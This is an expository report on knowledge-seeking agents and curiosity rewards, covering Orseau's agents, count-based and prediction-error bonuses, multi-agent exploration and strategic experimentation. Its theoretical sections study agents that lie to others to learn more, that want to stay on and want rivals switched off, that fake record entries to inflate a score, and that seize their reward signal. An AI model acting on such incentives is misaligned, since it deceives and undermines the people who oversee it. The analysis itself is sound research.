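Orseau's original agent seeks percepts that it considers improbable. A percept earns it −log₂ ξ(e), which comes to 1 bit if the agent gave the percept a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits if it gave it 1/1024. What it expects to earn is the entropy of the mixture, so this version is called entropy-seeking:

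H = −Σ_e ξ(e) · log₂ ξ(e)

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced it with an information-seeking version, which earns the change in its beliefs about which environment it is in. Its expected earnings are

I = Σ_ν p(ν) · Σ_e ν(e) · log₂ [ν(e)/ξ(e)]

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predictions of ν differ from the average. I is therefore large when the environments the agent considers probable make different predictions about what will happen next. If their predictions are all the same, every ν(e) equals ξ(e), the logarithms are zero, and the agent expects to learn nothing.

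To plan ahead, the agent replaces the single percept e with the whole sequence of percepts up to the end of its lifetime. It then chooses the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every possible history) that maximizes H or I.

There are two ways to measure how much a single percept has taught the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use the divergence of the new weights from the old, whereas Aslanides and colleagues use the fall in the entropy of the weights. Suppose that an agent is 90 per cent sure of something and a percept brings it down to 50 per cent. The divergence is about 0.74 bits, but the entropy has risen by 0.53 bits, so by the second measure the agent has lost information. Both measures equal I when averaged over the percepts that the agent expects, so the choice between them makes no difference to this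 agent, although it will matter for the public record below.

The entropy-seeking agent has a problem with noise. As Aslanides and colleagues explain, a percept can be unpredictable because the agent is unsure which environment it is in, or because the environment itself is random. Subtracting one formula from the other separates the two:

H − I = Σ_ν p(ν) · [−Σ_e ν(e) · log₂ ν(e)]

The right-hand side is the average randomness of the environments, which would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. The entropy-seeking agent values that randomness as highly as knowledge. In a MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau admits that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever. Some curiosity rewards in trained systems have the same fault. If no environment in the class is random, the right-hand side is zero and the two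 agents are the same, as Jan Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

### A world with one bit to learn

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two possible environments, each with a weight of 1/2. Action α produces the percept 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, while β produces 0 in both. The table adds a third action, "static", which shows one of four patterns at random in either environment.

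| Action | Percept in ν₁ | Percept in ν₂ | Entropy H | Expected information I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| β | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Static | one of four, at random | one of four, at random | 2 bits | 0 bits |

For α, the mixture gives each percept a probability of 1/2, while the true environment gives one of them a probability of 1. The logarithm is therefore log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, whichever environment is real. An information-seeking agent with a ten-step lifetime takes α at some point and has nothing else to learn. An entropy-seeking agent chooses static all ten times and receives a total reward of 20 bits. It never finds out which environment it is in, because taking α even once would replace a reward of 2 bits with a reward of 1.

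If α gave the wrong percept 10 per cent of the time, the percept's entropy would still be 1 bit, but the expected information would fall to 0.53 bits. The other 0.47 bits would be noise.

In Leike and Hutter's original version, the environments can also end. The agent's probability of receiving a percept is only 0.1 after α and 0.5 after β. If it applies the entropy formula without rescaling these probabilities, α is worth 0.43 bits and β is worth 0.5, so it prefers the action from which it can learn nothing. Rescaling the mixture so that the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to 1 fixes this and gives the values in the table.

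### What the agent is sure to learn

A reward-seeking agent such as AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, but may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Leike and Hutter report that Orseau and his co-authors proved both versions of the knowledge-seeking agent strongly asymptotically optimal in computable environments without randomness. This means that the value of what the agent does approaches the best value it could still achieve from its position. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and Orseau and colleagues prove this for random environments too.

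They also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In the interview, Orseau contrasts it with an agent whose only goal is to predict well. That agent might jump into a trap where every action has the same result, because prediction is easy there. The information-seeking agent places no value on such a trap, since there is nothing to find out in it.

The amount a knowledge-seeking agent can learn may be limited. Cohen and colleagues adjust the prior slightly so that its entropy is finite, which means the information an agent can expect to gain over its whole life is finite too. They use this to design a reward-seeking agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Its exploration falls toward zero as the remaining information runs out.

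These guarantees require the real environment to be in the agent's class, and they put no limit on how long convergence takes. Leike and Hutter also show that the ideal is far from a working program. An ordinary computer can approach a nearly optimal policy by improving its guesses, but it can't determine when a guess is good enough.

### Whose beliefs count

The weights p(ν) in the formula for I are the agent's own beliefs. If A and B run identical programs, each computes I from its own history, so when only A has taken action α, A's beliefs have moved by 1 bit and B's have not moved. Neither program contains a name or the word "I". Each refers to its holder because it receives the history of the machine it controls. V(w, A) and V(w, B) can therefore differ in the same world, so the goal is agent-relative.

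More specifically, it is a possession goal. The formula rewards changes in belief, but in expectation these changes add up to the difference between the agent's uncertainty now and its uncertainty at the end of its life. An agent that wants to learn as much as possible therefore in effect wants to end up knowing as much as possible.

The source of the knowledge makes no difference to Orseau's agent, because a report from B is a percept like any other. *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge* (2025) argues that learning from data about what another agent has learned, rather than from data about the matter itself, is not true knowledge acquisition. An agent built on that view might have something closer to an own-discovery goal. Orseau's agent doesn't have a priority goal either, since nothing in the formula depends on whether B knew first.

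The agent is also protected from a kind of cheating because the beliefs are its own. A reward-seeking agent may take control of the signal that delivers its reward. Orseau argues in the interview with MIRI that an agent can't fake knowledge this way, because it already knows whatever it would plant in its environment and so would learn nothing from it.

### Two such agents in one world

The following derivation is this report's own. Suppose A and B are both information-seeking agents and each is part of the other's environment. They have to be computable approximations of the ideal agent, because the ideal agent is not computable and a world containing one might not be in the other's class of environments.

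Suppose A has learned something that B doesn't know. Telling B affects A's utility only through what A perceives afterwards. If A would learn the same amount whether or not it told B, it is indifferent, and its choice depends on how its program breaks ties. A designer could make A share whenever there is a tie, without reducing what A learns.

But exact ties are probably rare. If telling B takes a step in which A could have learned g bits, and A can't make up for the lost step later, A shares only if it expects more than g bits in return. B might reciprocate, follow up the finding and report back, or stop using an instrument that A needs. A might also tell B something just to see how B reacts. If A can already predict B's reaction to the truth but not to a lie, A learns more by lying.

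A always wants to be informed, provided that reading takes little time. If B knows which of the two environments they are in, a reliable message from B is worth 1 bit, the same as taking action α. If B is right 90 per cent of the time, the message is worth 0.53 bits. A message from B is also worth 1 bit if A knows that B always lies. A message about something A already knows is worth nothing, so each agent would like the other to study something different and report it.

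This can lead to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are eleven yes-or-no facts, each worth 1 bit and each taking one step to check. A and B have six steps each. In the first five, A checks five facts and B checks five others. In the last step, each can either send its five findings to the other or check the eleventh fact, and reading a message takes no time. If both send, they end with 10 bits each. If both check, they end with 6. If only one sends, it ends with 5 bits and the other with 11. Each therefore does better by checking, whatever the other does.

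When they compete for an instrument, the threshold from the telescope example applies, with bits in place of probabilities of success. How much each agent wants the instrument also depends on what it already believes. If A thinks a hypothesis has a 50 per cent chance of being true, an observation that settles it is worth 1 bit to A. If B is already 99 per cent sure, the same observation is worth only 0.08 bits to B, so B has little reason to insist on making it. Competition is strongest between agents with the same beliefs, because they find the same observations informative.

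Computing time has no value in the formula, because the agent's mind is treated as outside the environment. Orseau acknowledges in the interview that this is unrealistic, and he and Mark Ring have worked on a framework in which the environment computes the agent. A real version of A would need processors, and with more of them it could plan further ahead and consider more environments. If A and B ran on the same machines, each would have a reason to want the other's share of the computing time, unless the other reported back what it learned with that share.

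A switched-off agent receives no percepts and learns nothing, so A has reason to stay on. A has reason to keep B on only if it can learn from B or about B. Suppose A learns 3 bits a day from its own work and 1 from B's reports, but could learn 6 a day if it also had B's electricity. A would then prefer B to be off, and B may likewise prefer A to be off.

Enough time would reduce these conflicts. If there is a finite amount to learn and both agents live long enough to learn all of it, they can disagree only about who goes first. If they also value late learning as much as early learning, they won't mind waiting.

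### When exploring is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that thorough exploration is dangerous for the explorer. Their theorems concern reward-seeking agents whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible in every computable environment, and assume that the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, such an agent is, with probability 1, either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means roughly that it eventually loses every opportunity to destroy itself. Incapacitation is also a loss, because a person who can't get at anything dangerous can't do very much. The paper's example is a mental hospital that keeps pens from its patients.

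The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action. If it had tried one only a finite number of times, there would be a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that has to do well in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, so it tries again. If each try destroys it with a probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

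Inq and another agent, BayesExp, explore in the same way as Orseau's agent. But the theorems don't cover Orseau's agent, and the proof doesn't carry over easily. The proof requires that the agent could receive maximal reward forever, which is impossible for an agent that can gain only a finite amount of information. Orseau's agent also avoids traps if it has evidence of them, but it may still enter one if it has no warning.

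A simple case shows how much risk the agent should accept. Suppose it expects 90 bits from safe experiments and another 10 from a dangerous one, which destroys it with probability p before it learns anything. If it has to do the dangerous experiment first, it should do so only if p is below 0.1, since only then does its expected total, 100(1 − p) bits, exceed the 90 it would get from the safe experiments alone. If it can choose the order, and has time for everything, it should leave the dangerous experiment until last. By then it has nothing else to learn, so survival no longer gives it a reason to avoid the risk, and it should go ahead even if p is 0.99.

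If A and B are both present, each would rather watch the other do the dangerous experiment. Cohen and colleagues propose a safer reward-seeking agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. This relies on a mentor who is willing to explore and can be trusted not to do anything catastrophic, and two knowledge-seeking agents that each wait for the other to explore have no such mentor.

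### Scoring a public record instead

An agent-neutral version of the goal, also the report's own, might count information gained by a public record instead of by the agent. Suppose the record has its own weights over the possible environments and updates them by Bayes's rule whenever A or B makes an entry. Both agents want this same record to gain as much information as possible, so its score is the same for both.

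In the case of the eleven facts, A and B now each prefer to send their findings to the record in the last step. The record gains 10 bits if both do and 5 if only one does, because unsent findings don't count. It would be better still if the instruments wrote to the record automatically, because A and B could then check all eleven facts in their six steps. Each would be willing to do the dangerous experiment if the other could record the result and carry on, and would want to survive only to contribute to the record.

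The goal doesn't require A or B to know what the record contains, except where this helps them avoid repeating work. An alternative goal could add up what each agent knows, so that what readers learn from the record also counts. But if the sum includes every agent that exists, A could raise it by creating many ignorant agents and teaching them facts that are already known.

A more serious problem with the record is that Orseau's argument against faking no longer works, because entries that A makes up teach A nothing but still change the record's probabilities. Suppose the record starts at 50 per cent on some question and treats each entry as an independent observation with a 90 per cent chance of being right. If A enters "yes", the record moves to 90 per cent, a divergence of 0.53 bits. If A then enters "no", it goes back to 50 per cent, which adds 0.74 bits. A can repeat this indefinitely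 and gain 1.27 bits for every two entries, without making any observations.

Counting the fall in entropy instead would stop this, since the record ends each cycle as uncertain as it began. But a confidently wrong record would then score as well as a confidently right one, and inventing results takes less work than finding them. A better measure is the logarithm of the weight the record gives to the true environment. A doesn't know which environment that is, but it expects the highest score when the record's weights match its own beliefs, so it has a reason to make honest entries. However, nobody else can check the score without already knowing the truth.

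Whether an agent could pursue such a goal depends on what its utility function can refer to. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, which they say includes those of Orseau's agents. Each function assigns a value to the agent's entire history. An optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events make less and less difference the further they are in the future. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. In one of their examples, the agent can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t at step t. It should collect the reward at some point, but it would always do better to wait one more step. A would face the same problem if it could add only one final entry to a record and the entry were worth more the longer A had worked on it, but a deadline would solve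 this.

Wyeth and Hutter also discuss environments that predict a history only up to some point. The usual interpretation is that the agent may die at that point. They argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next, and they examine a way of calculating value that assumes the worst continuation. If A has its original possession goal and takes the missing predictions to mean death, it only has to count what it has learned so far. If its goal is the record, A also has to estimate what B will add after A dies. If A assumes the worst continuation instead, it has to plan as though B would add nothing.

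A history in this framework consists of one agent's actions and percepts, so A's utility function can refer to the record only through what A has seen of it. If the function rewards A for seeing a full record, a screen that falsely shows one may be enough to earn the reward, even while B can see that the record is empty. The goal is then agent-relative again. To keep it agent-neutral, the function has to score A's best estimate of what the record contains, and A has to treat the screen only as evidence.

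## Curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

No computer can run Orseau's ideal agent, but since about 1990 researchers have trained ordinary programs with rewards for novelty, surprise or learning. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The reward is usually extrinsic, meaning that it comes from outside the program, like the score in a video game. Extrinsic rewards can be very rare. If a maze gives 1 point at the exit and nothing anywhere else, a program that moves at random may never reach the exit, and so have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the program computes from its own experience.

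These bonuses are all called curiosity, but they measure different things, so whether A gains or loses when B finds something out first depends on which bonus A receives.

### Four ways to compute the bonus

The simplest bonus depends on how often the program has been somewhere before. If N is the number of visits to a place, including the current one, the bonus can be

i = 1/√N

so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Each program uses its own counter. In a video game the same screen rarely appears twice, so in 2016 Marc Bellemare and his colleagues replaced the counter with a statistical model of how common similar screens had been. Their program explored 15 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, then a record, according to Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. The first level of this Atari game has 24 rooms, and its rewards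 can be hundreds of moves apart.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, instead reward a program when it fails to predict the results of its own actions. If the program had to predict every pixel, it would stay curious forever about leaves moving in a breeze. So one neural network looks at the images before and after an action and guesses what the action was. To do this, it learns to turn each image s into a list of numbers φ(s), which keeps what the actions affect and can drop the rest. A second network predicts the next list from the current list and the action. The bonus grows with the squared distance between its prediction φ̂ and the actual list:

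i = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next image and η is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. Both networks learn from the program's own experience. Pathak and colleagues tested the bonus in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, where the only other reward was for finding a vest. A program that started 270 steps from the vest always learned to find it if given the bonus, and never did otherwise. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a program that received no reward from the game got through more than 30 per cent of the first level.

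Random network distillation, the method that Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, also uses prediction error, but the prediction task is arbitrary. A "target" network with random weights, which never change, turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor f̂, learns to produce the same lists for the images that the program has seen. The bonus is the predictor's error:

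i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The lists have no meaning in themselves, but the method works because the predictor makes smaller errors on images like those it has trained on than on unfamiliar ones. With this bonus, a program averaged 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for the same training without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. One run visited all 24 rooms. As far as Burda and colleagues knew, no earlier program had beaten the human average without demonstrations by human players or access to the game's memory.

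The fourth bonus rewards improvement in a model and ignores the size of its errors. In the version that Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes, a program stores its whole history h and keeps looking for ways to compress it. When it finds a better compressor, it earns the number of bits saved:

i = L(h, old compressor) − L(h, new compressor)

L is the length of the compressed history. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes little space to write down and greatly shortens a record of falling apples. Schmidhuber had rewarded prediction error in 1990 and switched to rewarding improvement in prediction in 1991. By 1995 he was also using the divergence between an agent's beliefs before and after an observation, which Orseau's information-seeking agent maximises. Learning progress has no landmark score like those above, partly because measuring it takes a lot of computation.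 Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it.

### The noisy television

Suppose A's model can learn to predict a room, and its error there starts at 1 and halves with every visit. A bonus for prediction error gives A 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and never more than 2 in total. A television next door shows static, which nobody can predict, so the error there is 1 on every visit. From the second visit on, A earns more from the television than from the room, and it could stay there forever and learn nothing. With a bonus for learning progress, A would earn 0.5, then 0.25 and so on from the room, and nothing from the television. Schmidhuber's program would get no reward from static or from a dark room, because neither lets it compress its history any better.

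Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They used a nine-room maze with a reward only at the far end. A program without curiosity never found the goal, while one with a prediction-error bonus typically ended up reaching it every time. They then added a television and gave the program an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs still ended up reaching the goal consistently. A better model would not solve the problem. If the bonus is the one that Orseau's entropy-seeking agent earns, and there are 30 equally likely channels, a program with a perfect model still earns 4.9 bits each time it switches the channel.

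The method of Pathak and colleagues filters out some kinds of noise. When they replaced 40 per cent of the program's view with static, it still found the vest every time. But this static was unrelated to the program's actions, whereas the television changes channel because the program presses a button. The first network can therefore use the picture to help identify which action the program took. The television in the maze also slowed down programs with this kind of filter.

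The problem can also arise without a television. The version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that Burda and colleagues used sometimes repeats the player's last move at random. A program with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen went back and forth between two rooms, because at the doorway it couldn't predict which room the next step would leave it in. It scored 400. Random network distillation avoids this because f(x) depends only on the current screen, so the right answer involves no chance. Even so, static never shows the same picture twice, so the error there falls only if what the predictor learns from some pictures carries over to others. Visit counts have a worse version of the problem, because N is always 1 if every picture counts as a new place.

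Another agent can distract a curious agent as the television does. Pathak and colleagues list other agents among the possible distractions, since their movements may be hard to predict and irrelevant. If A is rewarded for prediction error, it gains from having an erratic B nearby and gains little from a predictable one.

### What A earns when B gets there first

All four bonuses are agent-relative. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes interestingness as a relation between an object and the learner's current state. If A has visited a room 99 times and B has never been there, the next visit earns A a bonus of 0.1 and B a bonus of 1, even if they run identical code.

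But the value of B's findings to A depends on the bonus. With a count-based bonus, a detailed report from B about a room does not change A's visit count, so A still earns the full bonus for going there. This resembles an own-discovery goal because A has to visit the room itself, whether or not B went first, but A doesn't need to understand what it sees.

When the bonus is based on prediction error, the effect of B's findings on A's reward depends on how they reach A. If A reads a report as part of what it observes, it receives a bonus for as long as it can't predict the words, and random letters might produce a larger bonus than a true report would. If engineers instead train A's model on B's recordings of the room, A's error falls before it reaches the room, so A knows more but loses the bonus. An agent that only maximised this bonus would avoid B's recordings, and would get the most reward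 if its model never improved.

A reward for learning progress can make B's findings valuable to A. Suppose A has recorded 1,000 measurements of falling stones, at 20 bits each, and B sends it a 500-bit law that reduces each measurement to 5 bits. A's record shrinks from 20,000 bits to 5,500, including the law. A therefore earns a reward of about 14,500 bits, much as it would if it had found the law itself, which is how a possession goal works. If A had no measurements of falling things, the law would save no space and A would earn nothing. As with Orseau's agent, B earns nothing for sending the law unless it gets something useful in return.

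The table shows the reward A would get from ten visits each to the room where the error halves, the same room after training on recordings has reduced A's error to zero, and the television. For random network distillation, the predictor's error is also assumed to start at 1 and halve.

| Bonus | A explores the room | A trains on B's recordings first | A watches the television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, A's own counter | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0, or 10 if every picture counts as a new place |
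| Prediction error | 2.0 | 0 | 10 |
| Random network distillation | 2.0 | 0 | depends on how well the predictor generalises |
| Learning progress | 1.0 | 1.0 or 0 | 0 |

The entry "1.0 or 0" depends on a choice by A's designers. If they count any improvement in A's model as progress, A earns 1.0 during training, before it visits the room. If they count only improvements that follow A's own actions, A earns 0 because the recordings have already produced the improvement. Even well-meaning designers may struggle to give credit correctly because, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out, it is difficult to tell which pieces of data in a large batch improved the model.

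Agent-relative bonuses don't always set agents against each other. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained both sides in a two-player game of *Pong* with curiosity as the only reward. Although *Pong*'s scoring is zero-sum, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down. A likely reason is that losing the ball takes both sides back to the start of the game, which they already know well. However, a single network controlled both paddles through separate outputs, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that learn separately.

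### Two agents and one counter

If A and B explore the same building, each with its own counter, each earns a bonus of 1/√N for entering a room, where N is the number of times that agent has entered it, including this visit. Both earn 1 for entering the same new room, the same as they would for entering two different ones, so the reward doesn't discourage duplicate effort. After ten steps, they may both have seen the same ten rooms when they could have seen twenty between them.

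An obvious remedy is to give the agents a single shared counter. The first to enter a room then earns 1 and the second earns 1/√2, or about 0.71. If another new room is equally close, the second agent should go there instead. This reduces duplicate effort, but it also makes novelty a rival good, because A's visit leaves less of it for B. If there is only one new room, each agent wants to be first. If there are two, and the delay in reaching the farther one lowers its reward by 0.2, that room is worth 0.8. This is more than an agent would earn by coming second in the near room, so the agents will split up, but each would prefer the near room. Each would also earn more if the counter didn't record the other's visits.

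When agents share a count of how often each state has been visited, the curiosity bonus resembles a priority goal, which is a goal of being first to discover something, except that the second agent to reach a state still receives a large share of what the first received. Scientists who race for credit often face a larger gap between first and second.

A designer could also give both agents the sum of the two bonuses. The table shows what the agents earn in each of the four combinations, assuming both rooms are equally close.

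| Design | Both enter the same room | They enter different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate counters, own bonus | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Shared counter, own bonus | 1, 0.71 | 1, 1 |
| Separate counters, total to both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Shared counter, total to both | 1.71, 1.71 | 2, 2 |

Giving both agents the total makes the reward agent-neutral, so they rank outcomes the same way. But with separate counters, they have no reason to avoid duplicating each other's work. Only the last design gives them both a common ranking and a reason to split up. If the second room is further away, they will agree that one of them should go there, since the total is 1.8 rather than 1.71, and the one that goes will get the same reward as the other.

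Agents that use a common counter still share only the number of visits. B's bonus for a room falls when A visits it, whether or not A tells B what the room contains.

### Bonuses for teams

*Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) tests several designs between these extremes. Each agent counts its own visits to a place, and the place's novelty to that agent is 1/N^0.7, where N is the count. An agent's bonus for being in a place can depend on how novel the place is to every member of the team. Iqbal and Sha require that the bonus not rise when the place becomes less novel to any agent. They also require that it approach zero when the place is no longer novel to the agent itself, so that the agent doesn't keep exploring a place only because it is still novel to teammates.

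The "independent" bonus is the agent's own novelty. The "minimum" bonus is the lowest novelty the place has for any agent, so if A has visited four times and B arrives for the first time, B earns 0.38 instead of 1. "Covering" rewards an agent only in places that are more novel to it than to the average agent. "Burrowing" rewards it only in places that are less novel to it than to the average agent, which keeps it in the area it is already exploring until it reaches a dead end. The "leader-follower" design gives one agent the burrowing bonus and the others the covering bonus. Taken literally, covering breaks the first condition. If A and B have visited a place equally often, A earns nothing there, but it may start to earn a bonus after B has gone back a few times.

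The agents had to find treasure in a grid of rooms, and the whole team also received an extrinsic reward for each treasure. In one task they had to collect all the treasures between them, in another they all had to collect the same one, and in a third each had its own to find. The table shows the average number of treasures two agents collected over six runs, out of a maximum of 2.

| Bonus | Collect all the treasures | All collect the same one | Each collects its own |
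|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.14 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| Minimum | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Covering | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| Burrowing | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Leader-follower | 0.18 | 1.73 | 0.83 |
| Learned choice among them | 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.00 |

Independent explorers did badly when they needed to split up but perfectly when they needed to end up in the same place. No fixed bonus was best on every task. The last row shows Iqbal and Sha's method, which picks one of the bonuses at the start of each attempt and gradually favours those that have led to the most treasure. The figures are averages over runs that varied widely, and the method did less well with bigger teams. With four agents and four treasures to collect between them, it found only 2.04 on average, though this was still the best result.

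The minimum bonus failed when one agent was the first to explore every area that contained treasure. Its teammates then had little reason to go there, so they didn't learn about the treasure. The bonus was based on what the team had seen, but each agent knew only what it had seen itself. Sharing information about novelty can therefore leave a team worse off if the agents do not also share what they found.

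Iqbal and Sha also tried treating the team as a single agent, with a bonus based on how often its members had been in their current combination of positions. This reward is the same for every agent, but the agents learned more slowly with it. In a building with 100 positions, two agents can occupy 10,000 combinations, so they can keep earning large bonuses for new combinations long after both have seen every position. An agent-neutral reward prevents a conflict over novelty, but it can still reward exploration that isn't useful.

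Other designs reward agents for affecting each other. Iqbal and Sha describe one by Natasha Jaques and colleagues that rewards the actions with the biggest effect on other agents' behaviour. They also describe a later one by Wang and colleagues that rewards an agent for going where it can influence what happens to others, for example by unlocking a door for them. Influence differs from information, and an agent could also influence a teammate by blocking a corridor. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists further approaches, including one that learns a separate intrinsic reward for each team member.

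A similar problem arises when one program plays many copies of a game at once. Burda and colleagues ran up to 1,024 copies of *Montezuma's Revenge* with one shared predictor. If the predictor had trained on all their data, rooms would have lost their novelty much faster than with 32 copies, perhaps before the policy (the part of the program that chooses actions) had learned to reach them. So they trained the predictor on only as much data as 32 copies would produce, while the policy learned from all of it. They could discard the rest of the predictor's data because the predictor was used only to produce the bonus. The copies didn't compete for novelty, since a single policy controlled them all.

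### Rewarding language models for finding things out

Researchers have also used information gain to train systems that ask questions. In *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016) trained a program to ask to see small blocks of a hidden picture, such as a photograph of a face, and predict the rest. Its reward for each question was how much the answer improved its prediction of the whole picture. It got almost no reward for asking to see a block it could already predict, and it couldn't ask to see the same block twice.

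Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, apply the idea to language models that search for documents. The model answers a question several times without the documents and several times with them. A separate model groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one. The reward for the search is

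i = log p(correct answer, with the documents) − log p(correct answer, without them)

where p is the probability that the language model itself gives to the group containing the correct answer. If the documents raise it from 0.2 to 0.8, the search earns 2 bits, using logarithms to base 2. If they mislead the model and lower it from 0.2 to 0.1, the search loses 1 bit. Hu and colleagues considered rewarding any fall in the model's uncertainty, but a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. Their model also earns a reward for getting the final answer right. They report average improvements of up to 5.4 per cent over other systems that search for documents.

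This reward is agent-relative because it depends on the model's own probabilities. A document that gets one model a reward of 2 bits may get nothing for another that already assigns the correct answer a probability of 1. The model is also rewarded for being told things, since the documents are other people's reports, and their writers get no reward when the model reads them. Computing the reward requires a correct answer, so somebody must know the answer before training starts. The reward can therefore teach a model to look things up, but it can't directly reward finding out something that nobody knows.

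Other researchers want models to choose or produce their own training material. Herrmann and Schmidhuber cite work from 2025 that measures information gain in a model's internal variables or in its predictions of data it already has. They object that these measures reveal how much there was to learn only after the model has learned it. They therefore study when past progress predicts future progress, and prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one.

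An alternative is to ask a language model which tasks look interesting. Its answer reflects the human writing it was trained on, and two agents that consult the same model would get the same answer whatever each already knows. This would make the reward less agent-relative, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that an artificial system could always learn most from what humans would want to learn next. If both agents use the same answer, they may also duplicate each other's work.

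### Does a curiosity reward produce a curious agent?

A program that earns a reward during training doesn't necessarily want that reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that rewards shape a program's habits but need not become its goal. In the same year, Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave an example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program on a game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end.

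In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a more advanced agent, one that plans ahead and forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, would probably come to pursue the reward signal itself, and would take control of it if it could. Their argument depends on the agent having such hypotheses and acting on them, and it is far from clear that a program that has learned to play *Super Mario Bros.* does either.

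To pursue novelty as a goal, a program also needs a way to tell what is new to it. Schmidhuber recommends letting the part that chooses actions observe the state of the compressor. The policies in Iqbal and Sha's experiments receive only the agent's own current observation. The counters affect the reward during training, but a trained agent can't look up how often its teammates have visited a room. Training can only have taught it which way to go. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' language model can't calculate its reward for a question whose answer nobody has given it.

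Pathak and colleagues trained a policy on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* using only a curiosity reward, then ran it on other levels without further training, so the reward no longer affected it. On the third level it covered an average distance of 319, while a policy trained from scratch on that level covered only 42, even with more than three times as much training. The first policy had evidently learned something useful about running and jumping. On the second level, which takes place at night and looks very different, it covered only 32.

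Pathak and colleagues then trained the policy further on the third level, again with curiosity as the only reward. Its average distance fell from 319 to 98. The policy couldn't get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict everything before it, so it had almost no reward left and its skills decayed. They compare this to boredom, but unlike a bored explorer, the policy didn't look for something else to do.

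A high score in a game is not good evidence of a curious goal either. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues found that programs trained only on curiosity scored better than random play in 70 to 75 per cent of Atari games. They suggest that designers lay out games so that players who look for new things also score points. In such a game, a program that seeks novelty and one that has merely learned to keep moving forward may behave the same way.

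We therefore can't tell from the reward alone whether A would compete with B for a new room after training. A better test would be to stop A's training, put it in an unfamiliar building, and let it watch B enter one of two similar rooms. If A had learned to seek places that nobody has visited, it should choose whichever room B didn't enter. If A had only learned to turn left, it would turn left regardless of B's choice.

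## Experimenters who wait for others to pay for the answer

A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for exploring. But in most real research, the explorer spends time or money, and once a result is public, everyone else can use it without spending either. Agents that all want the same answer may then each wait for somebody else to look for it.

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, studied this problem using the two-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial named after a slot machine with two levers. A player repeatedly chooses between two options and learns about an option by using it. Bolton and Harris gave several players the same bandit and let them learn from each other's trials. Information is then a public good, because everyone learns from a trial but only one player bears the burden of running it. Each player therefore has a reason to free-ride on the others.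 Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, found a version simple enough to solve with formulas. Their examples are health authorities testing a drug and oil companies drilling at a new site, but the model fits research just as well.

### Two laboratories and a new method

Suppose laboratories A and B can each divide their time between a standard method and a new one. The standard method yields results worth 1 a year. If the new method is sound, it yields a result worth 20 about once every ten years of full-time use, an average of 2 a year. If it is unsound, it yields nothing. The method is sound for both laboratories or for neither. Each laboratory sees everything the other does and finds, so they always assign the same probability p to the method being sound. The first result from the new method in either laboratory proves that it is sound,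 and both then switch to it permanently.

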